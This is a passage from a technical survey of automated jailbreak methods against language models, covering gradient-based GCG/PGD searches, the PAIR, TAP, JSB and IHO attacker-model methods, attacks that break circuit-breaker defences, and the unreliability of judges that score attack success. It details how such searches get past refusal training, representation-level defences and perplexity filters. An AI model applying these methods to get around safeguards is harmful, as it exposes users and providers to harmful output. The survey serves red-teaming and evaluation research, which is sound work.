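The main experiment used 200 HarmBench requests, five open models and two search methods, GCG and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD lets each position in the prompt hold a blend of tokens, adjusts the blends gradually and then rounds them to real tokens. The team kept the settings of both searches unchanged when it replaced the objective. An attack succeeded if HarmBench's judge output "yes" for the model's greedy answer, and each request got one trial.

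| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, expected reward | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new objective did better in all ten comparisons and roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B. That doubling makes the objective look more important than it is, since PGD reached 57% on the same model with the old objective.

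On a model without special defences, optimising for a well-chosen fixed opening can work nearly as well as optimising for a judge's score of every answer. When the team gave ordinary GCG the model-specific openings that AdvPrefix selects, its success rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 35% to 70%, compared with 73% for the expected reward. Using those openings as seeds for the expected reward gave 81%.

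Tests by other teams mostly agree. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* compares the two objectives on 100 requests from AdvBench, the collection released with the original GCG paper. Optimising the expected reward succeeded much more often than GCG's objective on Vicuna (54% against 27%), Qwen2.5 (64% against 19%) and Mistral (65% against 22%), but less often on Llama 3 (27% against 42%), the model on which it had doubled GCG's success. The paper promotes a rival attack and uses its own scorer, and its 27% for GCG on Vicuna is far below what other studies found. Still, the figures suggest that the size of the gain depends heavily on the set-up.

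Xu and colleagues tried both objectives on agents built on Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. On AgentHarm, where the user asks the agent to do something harmful, the success rate rose from 37.5% to 50.6% on Llama and from 89.2% to 98.3% on Ministral. On InjecAgent, a prompt injection test, it rose from 30% to 47% and from 31% to 38%. In a simulated web shop, where the attacker wanted the agent to pick a particular product, neither objective got above 7%. The team's own attack approximates π by writing the attacker's target into answers the agent has just produced, then making those edited answers more likely. It reached 27% and 37% in the shop.

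### Breaking circuit breakers without a probe

The most informative test was against circuit breakers, a defence that works on a model's activations. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) observe that refusal training leaves the model able to produce harmful answers, so an attack that gets past the refusal can still elicit them. Circuit breakers are meant to disrupt the internal states that produce harmful text, whatever prompt led to them.

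The defenders train a copy of the model on two sets of text. For harmful text, let h be the original model's activations and h′ the copy's. The training loss is

max(0, cos(h, h′)),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Minimising this loss turns the copy's activations away from the original's until they have nothing in common. For harmless text, a second loss penalises any distance between h and h′, so that the model stays useful. For much of the harmful text the team removed the request and kept only the answer, because a model that saw the request might simply go into its usual refusal state. After this training, a model that begins a harmful answer tends to break off into a refusal or nonsense.

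In the defenders' own tests on Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5%, and prefilling's fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The prefilling result helps explain the GCG result. If the model hardly ever completes a harmful answer even when the attacker forces the opening, a search that only makes the opening likely can achieve almost nothing.

Geisler and colleagues confirmed that GCG with a fixed opening almost never worked, succeeding on 2% of requests. Their new objective, the expected reward, succeeded on 23% with the ordinary opening as the seed. In their abstract, they report a rise from 2% to 50%, but the 50% covers only requests for which they had already broken the undefended Llama 3, and the attack used the harmful answers from those successes as seeds. A fairer comparison uses AdvPrefix's openings for both objectives on all the requests. The success rate was 14% with the openings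 as fixed targets and 48% with them as seeds for the expected reward.

An attack with a behavioural objective overcame a defence built into the model's representations without reading or targeting any activations. The defence had blocked one route to a harmful answer. An attack rewarded for any harmful answer could look for other routes, while one tied to a particular phrase could not. The seeds mattered almost as much as the objective, since changing them raised the success rate from 23% to about 48%. The attacker used a good example of the desired answer where a probe-guided attacker would have used a reading of the model's internal state. The experiment didn't include a probe-guided attack, so it doesn't show whether one would have succeeded more often or with less computation.

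Some of the successes may also be less useful than the figures suggest, because the defended model often began to stutter late in its answers, and the same judge guided the search and counted the successes.

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) had already broken the defence on 100% of requests, but their attack needed more access to the model. They changed the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. No typed prompt could produce those inputs, whereas a suffix found with the expected reward is ordinary text.

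### What the method costs

Ordinary GCG took about 1.3 seconds per step on Llama 3 8B with one high-end graphics processor. Optimising the expected reward took 2.6 seconds per step when the answers were short refusals and up to 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful, so steps become slower as the attack starts to succeed. Of the 13.2 seconds, writing the answers took 3.4 and judging them took 0.6. Most of the rest was spent choosing among hundreds of candidate suffixes, because the program has to measure how likely each suffix makes the longer answers.

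The extra computation per step can still be worthwhile. Geisler and colleagues ran ordinary GCG for ten times its usual number of steps and compared success rates at equal running time. On Llama 3 8B, optimising the expected reward gave a higher success rate over most of the range of running times.

The effect of relying on a judge is harder to measure. In the GCG experiments, the same judge guided the search and counted its successes. The PGD experiments used a smaller judge, based on Mistral 7B, to guide the search, so its scores can be compared with those of HarmBench's main judge. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the success rate with the REINFORCE objective was 96% according to the guiding judge and 70% according to the main judge, for answers of the same length. With the fixed-opening objective, which uses no judge during the search, the two rates differed by only 8 points (66% and 58%). The wider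 gap with REINFORCE is what one would expect if the search had partly overfitted to its own judge. Even so, the success rate according to the main judge was higher with REINFORCE, at 70% compared with 58%. On Llama 3 8B, though, the main judge's rate was lower with REINFORCE at that answer length (48% compared with 55%), and REINFORCE did better only when longer answers were judged.

Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in a random sample of their successful attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a human audit that includes this attack, warns that using a judge within the search creates pressure to exploit the judge's mistakes.

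The method is also still white-box, because it computes gradients through the model's weights. But those gradients may matter less than the objective. GCG uses its objective twice at each step, first to propose token swaps and then to choose among them. On Llama 3 8B, proposing swaps at random and choosing among them by expected reward beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. This choice still requires the probabilities the model assigns to particular answers under each candidate prompt. An attacker who sees only finished text can't calculate those probabilities, but can still use a judge to score each answer.

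## A language model that rewrites the prompt (PAIR, TAP and successors)

An attacker who sees only a model's text output can still read the answer, work out why the prompt failed and rewrite it, as people do when they jailbreak models by hand. Two methods from 2023, PAIR and TAP, automate this with a second language model, called the attacker model. Researchers still use both as baselines.

### PAIR: one line of revision

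The older method is Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). The attacker model receives a harmful request as its goal and writes a prompt. The target answers without seeing any earlier attempts, and a judge decides whether the answer fulfils the request. The search ends if it does. Otherwise, the program adds the prompt, the answer and the verdict to the conversation of the attacker model, which then writes a short assessment of what to improve, followed by a new prompt.

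The judge's output therefore determines when the search stops and gives the attacker model feedback. It doesn't select which prompt to revise, because the attacker always revises its previous one. If the judge misses a success, the search continues and may end in a reported failure. Chao and colleagues accepted this risk by choosing Llama Guard, which rarely labelled a harmless answer as a jailbreak but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks in their check against human labels.

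Most of PAIR's successes came on the first or second attempt. Later revisions added less and less, and in very long conversations the attacker model started repeating itself. PAIR therefore ran many short conversations in parallel, with at most 90 queries per request. On 100 requests, it succeeded 88% of the time against Vicuna 13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2 and never against Claude 2, all now old models. A success on Vicuna took ten queries on average. GCG, which was allowed far more queries, succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna.

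### TAP: branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). At each step, the attacker model writes several revisions of each prompt instead of one, and the program keeps only the most promising ones. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search.

Suppose the program holds two prompts, A and B, in one round against the cooking assistant that refuses pancake recipes. The attacker model writes two revisions of each. The judge scores the assistant's answers from 1 to 10, and a 10 ends the search.

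| Revision | Still asks for the recipe? | Assistant's answer | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Refusal | 1 | Dropped |
| A2 | Yes | Ingredients without quantities | 4 | Kept |
| B1 | No, asks how to clean a pan | Not sent to the assistant | None | Dropped |
| B2 | Yes | Remarks on how batter should look | 3 | Kept |

In the next round the attacker model revises A2 and B2, with the earlier answers and scores in view.

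TAP uses its judge in two ways. Before TAP sends a prompt to the target, the judge checks that it still makes the original request, which saves queries and stops the search from drifting towards easier questions. After the target answers, the judge's score determines whether the search stops and, unlike in PAIR, which prompts are kept, so a mistaken low score can discard the most promising prompt.

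Mehrotra and colleagues tested the two additions on GPT-4 Turbo with 50 requests. The full method succeeded on 84% of them, using 22.5 queries on average. Without the on-topic check, the success rate fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose to 55.4, partly because off-topic prompts could displace better ones. Without branching, the success rate was 48%, even though the team ran that version 40 times per request and counted the request as a success if any run succeeded. On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 94% of requests with 16 queries, compared with 78% and 40 queries for PAIR. TAP also had a higher success rate on Claude 3 Opus, 60% against 24%, but it used more queries, 116 against 55.

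### Several scores instead of one

A score of 3 out of 10 doesn't tell the attacker model whether an answer was too vague or left out half of what it wanted. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, address this with the Jev-Guided Strategy Bandit (JSB). Jev is an evaluation model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing out a verdict, and it can answer several questions in one call. JSB asks it how the answer treats the request (for example, whether it refuses, complies or changes the subject), how relevant the answer is, how specific and how complete. The search then maximises

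m = P(engages) × S,

where P(engages) is the probability that the answer at least partly complies and S is its specificity, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the cooking assistant gives exact quantities but no cooking method. Jev might assign P(engages) = 0.9, S = 0.67 and a completeness of 0.5, so m = 0.6. Another answer covers both ingredients and method but only in general terms, with S = 0.33 and a completeness of 1, so m = 0.3. If either answer improves on earlier ones, JSB keeps the approach that produced it. It then directs the attacker model to ask for the missing method in the first case and for more detail in the second. If an answer brings no improvement or doesn't engage with the request, JSB switches to another approach from a prewritten library. When a line of attack runs out of approaches, JSB restarts it from the best attempt in any line.

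Tan and colleagues tested JSB on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two sets of 100 harmful requests. Across the ten combinations of model and request set, with ten target queries per request, JSB's success rate averaged 89.8%, compared with 79.8% for TAP and 68.8% for PAIR. These rates are based on HarmBench's judge, which was not used in the search. JSB also scored highest in every combination on StrongREJECT, a second independent judge that rates from 0 to 1 how far an answer fulfils the harmful request.

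JSB's lead over TAP was smaller on two of the three closed models, all of which were lightweight versions. JSB succeeded on 66% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (62% for TAP), 78% to GPT-4.1 mini (67% for TAP) and 19% to Claude Haiku 5.5 (15% for TAP). Each model was tested on 100 requests, so the gap on Claude is four requests.

The team's further tests varied the conditions of the attack:

- *Query budget.* Going from 10 to 40 queries raised the average on the open models only from 84.4% to 86.8% on the harder set of requests. On Claude Haiku 5.5, going from 5 to 40 raised it from 14% to 31%.
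- *Stopping rule.* Demanding a higher score before stopping raised success from 83.2% to 90.6% and the average number of queries from 6.7 to 13.0. A still stricter rule used 22.3 queries and gained nothing.
- *Attacker model.* A weaker attacker model hurt JSB less than it hurt its rivals.

None of these tests removes a component of JSB. JSB differs from TAP in its judge, its library of approaches and its rules for switching, so the comparison can't show that the diagnostic scores produced the gain. Showing that would require testing a version of JSB with the same library and judge but only one score.

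### How much the revising contributes

After five queries, JSB already led its strongest rival by 12 to 14 points on three of the open models. It runs more than five lines of attack side by side, so if they advance together, it had not revised any prompts by then. In that case, the library of approaches, or Jev's choice among the first answers, would explain the early lead better than the diagnostic feedback does. PAIR's early successes also suggest that the first prompt matters a lot.

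Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, tested whether requests in Chinese dialects get past safeguards because of the dialect. On GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner, plain translations of 50 harmful requests succeeded at most 8% of the time. When an optimiser could choose among strategies for framing the request, the rate was 98% to 100%, in standard Mandarin as well as in dialect. A generic set with no cultural content did equally well and needed little more than one query per request.

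An attack that needs about one query hardly revises its prompt. Xu cautions that the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the chosen strategy from that of repeated search, and that the near-perfect success rates depend on how the judge is calibrated. More queries clearly helped JSB against Claude Haiku 5.5, but JSB used some of them to try new approaches, so the gain from revision is unclear even there.

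### Training the attacker on the judge's preferences

PAIR, TAP and JSB leave the attacker model's weights unchanged, and nothing it learns in one conversation carries over to the next. Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), from *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), trains the attacker model so that it can reuse what worked. The attacker is LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right.

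In each training cycle the attacker writes thousands of prompts, the target answers them and StrongREJECT scores the answers. For each harmful request, the program pairs prompts that got high scores with prompts that got low ones. It then trains the attacker with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for learning from such pairs. Let p⁺ be the better prompt and p⁻ the worse, π(p) the probability that the attacker now writes p, and π₀(p) that probability before training. The loss is

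−log σ(β [log(π(p⁺) / π₀(p⁺)) − log(π(p⁻) / π₀(p⁻))]),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β controls how strongly training holds the attacker to its starting point. Before training both ratios are 1, and the loss is 0.69. If the attacker becomes twice as likely to write p⁺ and half as likely to write p⁻, the bracket equals log 4 and, with β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

IHO uses the judge's scores only to choose pairs and computes gradients only through the attacker. It therefore needs only the text of the target's answers, unlike REINFORCE.

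The IHO team trained its attacker on 60 requests and tested it on 40 others, with 512 attempts at each. They counted a request as broken if any answer scored above 0.8. IHO broke 97% of the new requests on Qwen2.5 7B and 80% on Llama 3 8B. On Llama 3 defended with circuit breakers, it broke 72%, compared with 25% for the untrained diffusion attacker and 0% for GCG. With a separate harm detector added to the defended model, IHO still broke 57%.

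REINFORCE had already got past circuit breakers without reading activations, and IHO did so without using the target's probabilities either. How much training improved the attacker is less certain, because StrongREJECT was used both to guide the training and to count the successes. On the circuit-breaker model, training raised the success rate by 47 points under StrongREJECT, but only from 50% to 60% under HarmBench's judge. On two models with other defences, the gains were similar under both judges. One team member also labelled a sample of answers by hand, without knowing which attack had produced them. Correcting for the false positives lowered the estimated success rates, most of all on the circuit-breaker model, but IHO stayed clearly ahead of the untrained attacker.

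Training the attacker can also lower its success rate. When the team applied IHO to PAIR's attacker model, success rose on every target except the circuit-breaker model, where it fell even though the average harm score on new requests rose from 0.014 to 0.046. The team suspects that the attacker had learned to ask for milder things, which is the kind of drift that TAP's on-topic check is meant to catch.

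### Ordinary software with a harmful score

Shamsi and colleagues optimised their system-prompt attack with optimisers from DSPy, a programming framework that developers normally use to improve prompts for everyday tasks by supplying examples and a measure of quality. The team used 150 harmful questions as the examples and a danger score from GPT-5.1 as the measure of quality.

Of the three optimisers tested, SIMBA found the most dangerous system prompt for every target. Compared with the plain starting prompt, it raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.35 on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 0.22 to 0.62 on Llama 4 Maverick and from 0.65 to 0.77 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's score was already high, which left less room for an increase. SIMBA searches for one system prompt that works across many questions, whereas PAIR searches for a separate prompt for each request. The attack requires control of the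 system prompt, which a business building on a model usually has and an ordinary chatbot user does not.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The three 2026 attacks differ in almost everything that affects a success rate.

| Attack | Targets | Queries to the target | Judge for the reported result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSB | Five open models, three small closed ones | 10 per request | HarmBench | 89.8% average on open models, 19% to 78% on closed ones |
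| IHO | Eight open set-ups, five of them with added defences | 512 per request, after about 92,000 for training | StrongREJECT, above 0.8 | 45% to 97% on new requests |
| DSPy optimisers | Two open models, two closed ones | Not reported | GPT-5.1, which also guided the search | Average danger of 0.35 to 0.79 with the best optimiser |

JSB's 89.8% is based on one selected answer per request, while IHO counts a request as broken if any of 512 answers passes. With 512 chances, a judge that wrongly passes one harmless answer in a thousand would count about 40% of requests as broken even if the target never complied. The DSPy result is an average danger score rather than a success rate, so 0.35 could mean that about a third of the answers were fully dangerous or that all of them were mildly dangerous.

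Published success rates for older attacks vary widely with the scoring threshold, the requests and the judge. In the IHO team's tests on Qwen2.5 7B, PAIR succeeded on 60% of the training requests when an answer had to score above 0.8, and on 97% when it had to score above 0.5. Mehrotra and colleagues list a 54% success rate for GCG on Llama 2, taken from the PAIR paper. A later version of that paper, which used different requests and a different judge, reports 2%.

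Comparisons within a study are safer because the attacks share requests, targets and a final judge, but they can still favour one design. Tan and colleagues, for example, counted only the first ten queries of each search. That limit ends TAP's search after a round or two, although its settings allow up to ten rounds.

### What access to text alone buys

The main advantage of these attacks is that they work on closed models, and on whole products as well as the models inside them. IHO was tested on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model, through an interface with an undisclosed content filter. A probe on GLM's activations would not have covered this separate filter. An attacker trained against Qwen2.5 32B succeeded on 92.5% of requests within 128 attempts each, and one trained against GLM succeeded on 85%, a difference of three requests in 40. Attackers did not always transfer this well,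 and those trained against weakly protected models did badly against well-protected ones.

The attacks can also be fast and cheap. PAIR took about half a minute and cost about three cents per success on Vicuna, while GCG took nearly two hours on a high-end graphics processor.

When the attacker model writes ordinary language, testers can read the prompt and see what kind of argument or framing worked on the target. Readable prompts also get past some filters. A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable, such as GCG's gibberish. In Chao and colleagues' tests, it cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. This readability comes from the attacker model. Restricting an attack to text does not ensure it, and some of IHO's successful prompts remained highly improbable as language.

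Filters that judge meaning do better against readable prompts. On Qwen2.5 7B, checking the answers with Llama Guard cut JSB's success rate from 86% to 28%. Blocking answers with a high Jev score cut it to 1%, but JSB had not searched with that filter in place, and an attacker who knew about the filter could guide the search with another judge.

### Queries, refusals and weak attackers

Thousands of harmful queries are expensive and easy to notice. Training IHO took 15,360 queries in each of six cycles. The IHO team had planned to test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had been granted research access for red teaming.

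The attacker model may also refuse to help. Chao and colleagues tried three attacker models against Vicuna. GPT-3.5 had the lowest success rate, at 69%, compared with 78% for Vicuna and 88% for Mixtral, an open model. They suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and its trouble producing the required format.

An attacker model that doesn't refuse the task may still not be capable enough. When Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral with the smaller Vicuna 13B as the attacker, success against Qwen2.5 7B fell from 76% to 32% for TAP and from 57% to 37% for PAIR. JSB's success rate fell only from 86% to 78%, perhaps because its library supplies ideas that a weaker model wouldn't generate. A tester who had used only TAP with Vicuna would therefore have greatly overestimated Qwen's robustness.

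When the target refuses every prompt in a round, all the prompts get the same score and TAP chooses arbitrarily which to keep, so even a capable attacker model gets little guidance.

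## How often the judge is wrong

The attacks in the last two sections all rely on a judge to guide the search, end it or count the successes. A judge can flag a harmless answer as harmful (a false positive), which makes the attack look stronger than it is, or miss a harmful answer (a false negative), which makes the model look safer than it is.

How far to trust a reported success depends on the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful:

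precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Precision is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, which is the share of *harmless* answers that the judge flags. Suppose the cooking assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 20 contain a pancake recipe. The judge catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 100 answers. It classifies about 99% of all answers correctly, but only 18 of the roughly 118 answers it flags contain a recipe, so its precision is about 15%.

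A judge's precision depends partly on how often the model complies, so a figure from one collection of answers may not hold for another. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 answers from HarmBench's validation set. A dedicated harm classifier had a precision of 83.5% and caught 97.4% of the harmful answers. Judges have done much worse on answers produced by a wider range of attacks.

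### An audit with 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports five attacks on four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. The researchers drew 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests at random and had people label the answers. The attacks were GCG, GCG with REINFORCE's judge-based objective, PAIR, asking directly with repeated sampling, and Best-of-N (BoN). BoN sends many randomly altered copies of a request and picks out an answer that a judge considers harmful.

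The labellers scored each answer from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Answers that scored 3 (partial compliance with caveats or gaps) or higher counted as harmful. Labellers assessed whether the model had complied, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The team labelled 2,370 answers, and outside labellers who had passed a short quiz labelled the other 4,272. The team reviewed 90 of the outside labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

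The team then tested four judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. It used 2,746 answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones from every pairing of attack and model, so that random guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was barely better, and the paper gives it as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

The judge's accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On answers to direct requests, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and as much as 58% for Gemma 3 27B. Answers from the larger models were slightly easier to judge overall.

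A judge with a graded score could do badly just because its cut-off is in the wrong place. To test for this, the team measured AUROC, the probability that the judge gives a random harmful answer a higher score than a random harmless one. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG with REINFORCE to 0.64 for ordinary GCG, so moving the cut-off would not have fixed its poor performance.

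Combining judges did not help much either. The team measured agreement with a concordance score. If a fraction p of the judges flags an answer, the score is

S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With four judges, S is 1 when they are unanimous, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. For several requests the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels. Their mistakes also overlapped, and a vote can't correct mistakes that the judges share. On answers that all the other judges got wrong, one judge's accuracy was only 17%.

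### Optimising against errors and collecting them

When a judge's score guides an attack's search, as in REINFORCE and IHO, the search can optimise for whatever fools the judge.

More tries also make a false success more likely, even if the attack learns nothing about the judge's mistakes. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent mistakes, the chance of at least one false success is about 10% in ten tries and 63% in a hundred (1 − 0.99^100), even if the model never complies. BoN made up to 10,000 tries per request in the audit. With that many, a false success would be almost certain even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

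Testing the judge beforehand helps more with repeated sampling than with optimisation against the judge. Repeated sampling gives the judge more chances to make its usual mistakes, so a tester who knows its error rate can predict how many more mistakes to expect. Optimising against the judge can raise the error rate, because the search produces answers that were rare or absent when the tester tested the judge.

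*A Coin Flip for Safety* treats REINFORCE as an example of the first kind of exploitation and BoN as an example of the second. It classes direct requests, GCG and PAIR as attacks that work independently of the judge. But by the paper's own description, PAIR uses feedback from a judge. It also stops at the first reported success, so it too can collect false positives. The direct requests also involved repeated sampling. Comparing these three attacks with REINFORCE and BoN therefore can't show how much of a success rate comes from exploiting the judge. JailJudge has a lower AUROC for REINFORCE than for ordinary GCG, which is consistent with exploitation, but that result covers only one judge and one target model.

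The audit team also tracked human ratings of how harmful the answers were during each attack. The ratings stayed mostly flat as optimisation continued, which the team takes as a sign that attacks remove refusals without making the content more harmful.

However, people labelled only answers that a judge had already flagged. Suppose the judge flags 2 answers in 100 early in an attack and 40 in 100 later, and half of the flagged answers are harmful both times. The average label stays the same, although harmful answers rise from 1 in 100 to 20 in 100. The team acknowledges that its selection of answers probably raised the measured harmfulness at the start.

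### Correcting the success rate

The simplest correction is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision. If an attack reports 90% and only 30% of its flagged answers are really harmful, the corrected rate is

0.90 × 0.30 = 27%

A second attack with a reported rate of 60% and a precision of 80% would have a corrected rate of 48%, so the ranking of the two attacks would reverse. In the audit's main example, BoN had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared and the lowest corrected rate. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attacks rest on measurements too weak to support them, and differences in precision between attacks can be one cause.

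Multiplying by precision assumes that each success depends on a single flagged answer. If an attack has K flagged answers to a request, each with an independent probability p of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The team behind *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, the paper that introduced IHO, averages this over all B requests:

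corrected ASR = (1 / B) Σ_z [1 − (1 − p)^{K_z}]

K_z is the number of flagged answers to request z, and requests with none contribute zero. Take the attack that reports 90% with a precision of 30%, and suppose every request it supposedly broke has the same number of flagged answers:

| Flagged answers per request | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 87% |

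An attack with a given reported rate and precision can therefore be weak or strong. The audit's example ranked BoN last by simple multiplication, which ignores extra flagged answers. BoN may well have many of these because it samples so heavily.

But the second formula can overestimate how many requests the attack has broken, because a judge often repeats the same mistake on one request. Suppose every request has five flagged answers and the average precision is 30%. The formula then gives 83% of requests broken. If the precision is actually 60% on half the requests and zero on the other half, the attack has broken only about 49%. The IHO team warns that precision may vary between requests and that errors may be correlated.

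When there are few flagged answers, people can label them all. The IHO team did this for its untrained attacker on the model defended with circuit breakers, where only 65 answers had a StrongREJECT score above 0.8. The success rate was 36.7% by StrongREJECT's scores and 11.7% by the human labels. This attacker had not been trained on StrongREJECT's scores, so such training did not cause the gap.

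### The answers nobody labelled

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges are little better than a coin flip on a selected set of answers. Before labelling, the team scored every answer with StrongREJECT and kept only those above 0.5, because most answers to an attack are obvious refusals and paying people to label thousands of them would have used up the budget.

Having people label only the answers that StrongREJECT flags has a large effect on another judge's measured accuracy. Suppose an attack produces 900 obvious refusals and 100 flagged answers, and the other judge classifies all the refusals correctly but only half the flagged answers. Its accuracy is 95% over all 1,000 answers and 50% over the 100 flagged answers. The lower figure is more relevant to a reported success rate, which depends on the difficult answers, but it doesn't measure the judge's accuracy in general.

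The paper's figures for harmful answers also contain an error. It lists 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 answers. The paper reports elsewhere that the number of answers falls from level 1 to level 5. If so, the three harmful levels can't hold more than 60% of the answers, so the percentages, rather than the counts, must have been swapped.

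On that reading, people judged only about 22% of StrongREJECT's flagged answers to be harmful. This is a rough estimate of its precision at a cut-off of 0.5, and it depends on how many answers the team took from each attack and model. The paper also calls the split "relatively balanced", which fits neither version of the percentages.

Because nobody labelled the answers below 0.5, the audit can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that small changes that left answers just as harmful raised the share of harmful answers a judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points, and that attacks aimed at the judge could make it classify every answer as safe. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) also warns that adversaries can manipulate the verdicts of language models used as judges. Correcting for precision can only lower a success rate, so if the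 judge misses many harmful answers, the corrected rate may be further from the truth than the original.

### Choosing a judge to guide a search

The IHO team cites the audit's results and still uses StrongREJECT to train its attacker. It sets three requirements for a judge that guides optimisation:

- *A graded score.* HarmBench's judge, with its nearly all-or-nothing scores, provides little guidance on requests that the attack has not yet broken.
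- *Resistance to nonsense.* A judge that rewards the empty or incoherent text of a model defended with circuit breakers would teach the attacker to elicit more of it.
- *Low cost.* Each training cycle requires thousands of scores.

StrongREJECT scores refusals as zero and other answers by how specific and convincing they are. When the IHO team tried other judges, Aegis flagged empty answers as successes, and Llama Guard 3 and 4 gave high scores to toxic gibberish. JailJudge cost about three times as much to run as StrongREJECT.

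A judge can be good enough to guide a search and still be unsuitable for counting successes. Guiding a search only requires that answers with higher scores are harmful more often, even if many high-scoring answers are harmless. This would explain why IHO's trained attacker stayed ahead of the untrained one after the correction for false positives.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge's cut-off. The IHO team raised it from 0.5 to 0.8 to reduce false positives. On the 60 training requests, IHO's success rate against circuit breakers was 100% at the lower cut-off and 62% at the higher one. Judge error doesn't explain all of this difference, because the higher cut-off also rejects some answers that are harmful but vague.

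The IHO paper also uses a measure called EVUS, which avoids depending on a single cut-off by averaging the success rate over every cut-off from 0 to 1 and every number of tries up to the budget. In one of its examples, four answers each score 0.49. At a cut-off of 0.5, the success rate is zero, while EVUS is 0.49. If the scores are 0.51, 0, 0 and 0, the success rate rises to 100% and EVUS falls to 0.32. EVUS therefore treats four moderately harmful answers as worse than one, but it still relies on the judge's scores being right.

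### A judge that agreed with a person 98 times out of 100

Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, found their judge far more accurate. They compared Mechanistic AutoDAN, a prompt search guided by a probe, with the AutoDAN search it is based on. GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer was a successful jailbreak. To check it, the team sampled 50 answers it had counted as successes and 50 it had counted as failures. One person classified them without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it on 98 of the 100.

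The team also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. With half the answers in each category, chance agreement is 50%, so

κ = (0.98 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.96

Including 50 judged failures made high agreement easier, because many failures are probably plain refusals. But that can't explain the whole difference from the audit. Even if both disagreements were false positives, 48 of the 50 judged successes would be real, a precision of 96%. Because the sample is small, the true precision could be as low as about 86%, still far above the audit's 22%.

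How each team chose its answers probably explains part of the gap. Collu and colleagues took at most one answer per request from each attack run. The audit could include many answers to the same request, and an attack with 10,000 tries can produce many false positives on a request that the model never fulfils. Answers to such requests would then make up a large part of the audit's sample. The audit also included GCG's gibberish suffixes and BoN's random alterations, while the sample of 100 came from a single family of attacks.

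The teams also defined harm differently. Collu and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini whether the answer gave the user some harmful information. Because they cut answers off after 100 or 150 tokens, they told the judge to count an incomplete answer if it was heading towards harmful content. Suppose the cooking assistant replies, "Pancakes start with a batter, which you should leave to rest". This rule could count that as a success because it gives some of the forbidden information. In the audit, a labeller would have to choose between level 2 (harmless), which includes evasive answers with incomplete information, and level 3 (harmful), which includes incomplete instructions. StrongREJECT might give the same reply a low score because it isn't specific. A judge and a person may agree more easily under a rule as broad as the one Collu and colleagues used.

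The judges also differed. GPT-5-mini is a general chat model, while the audit tested judges built to assess safety. Gao found that the two kinds fail in opposite ways, with the dedicated classifier flagging too much. None of these studies varied the sample, the definition and the judge separately, so how much each contributes is still unknown.

The 98% agreement is good evidence that GPT-5-mini's verdicts were reliable for that experiment and definition, but it doesn't show that they would be as reliable for BoN's answers. Because only one person did the labelling, it also doesn't show how often people would disagree with each other.

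### Getting a more reliable success rate

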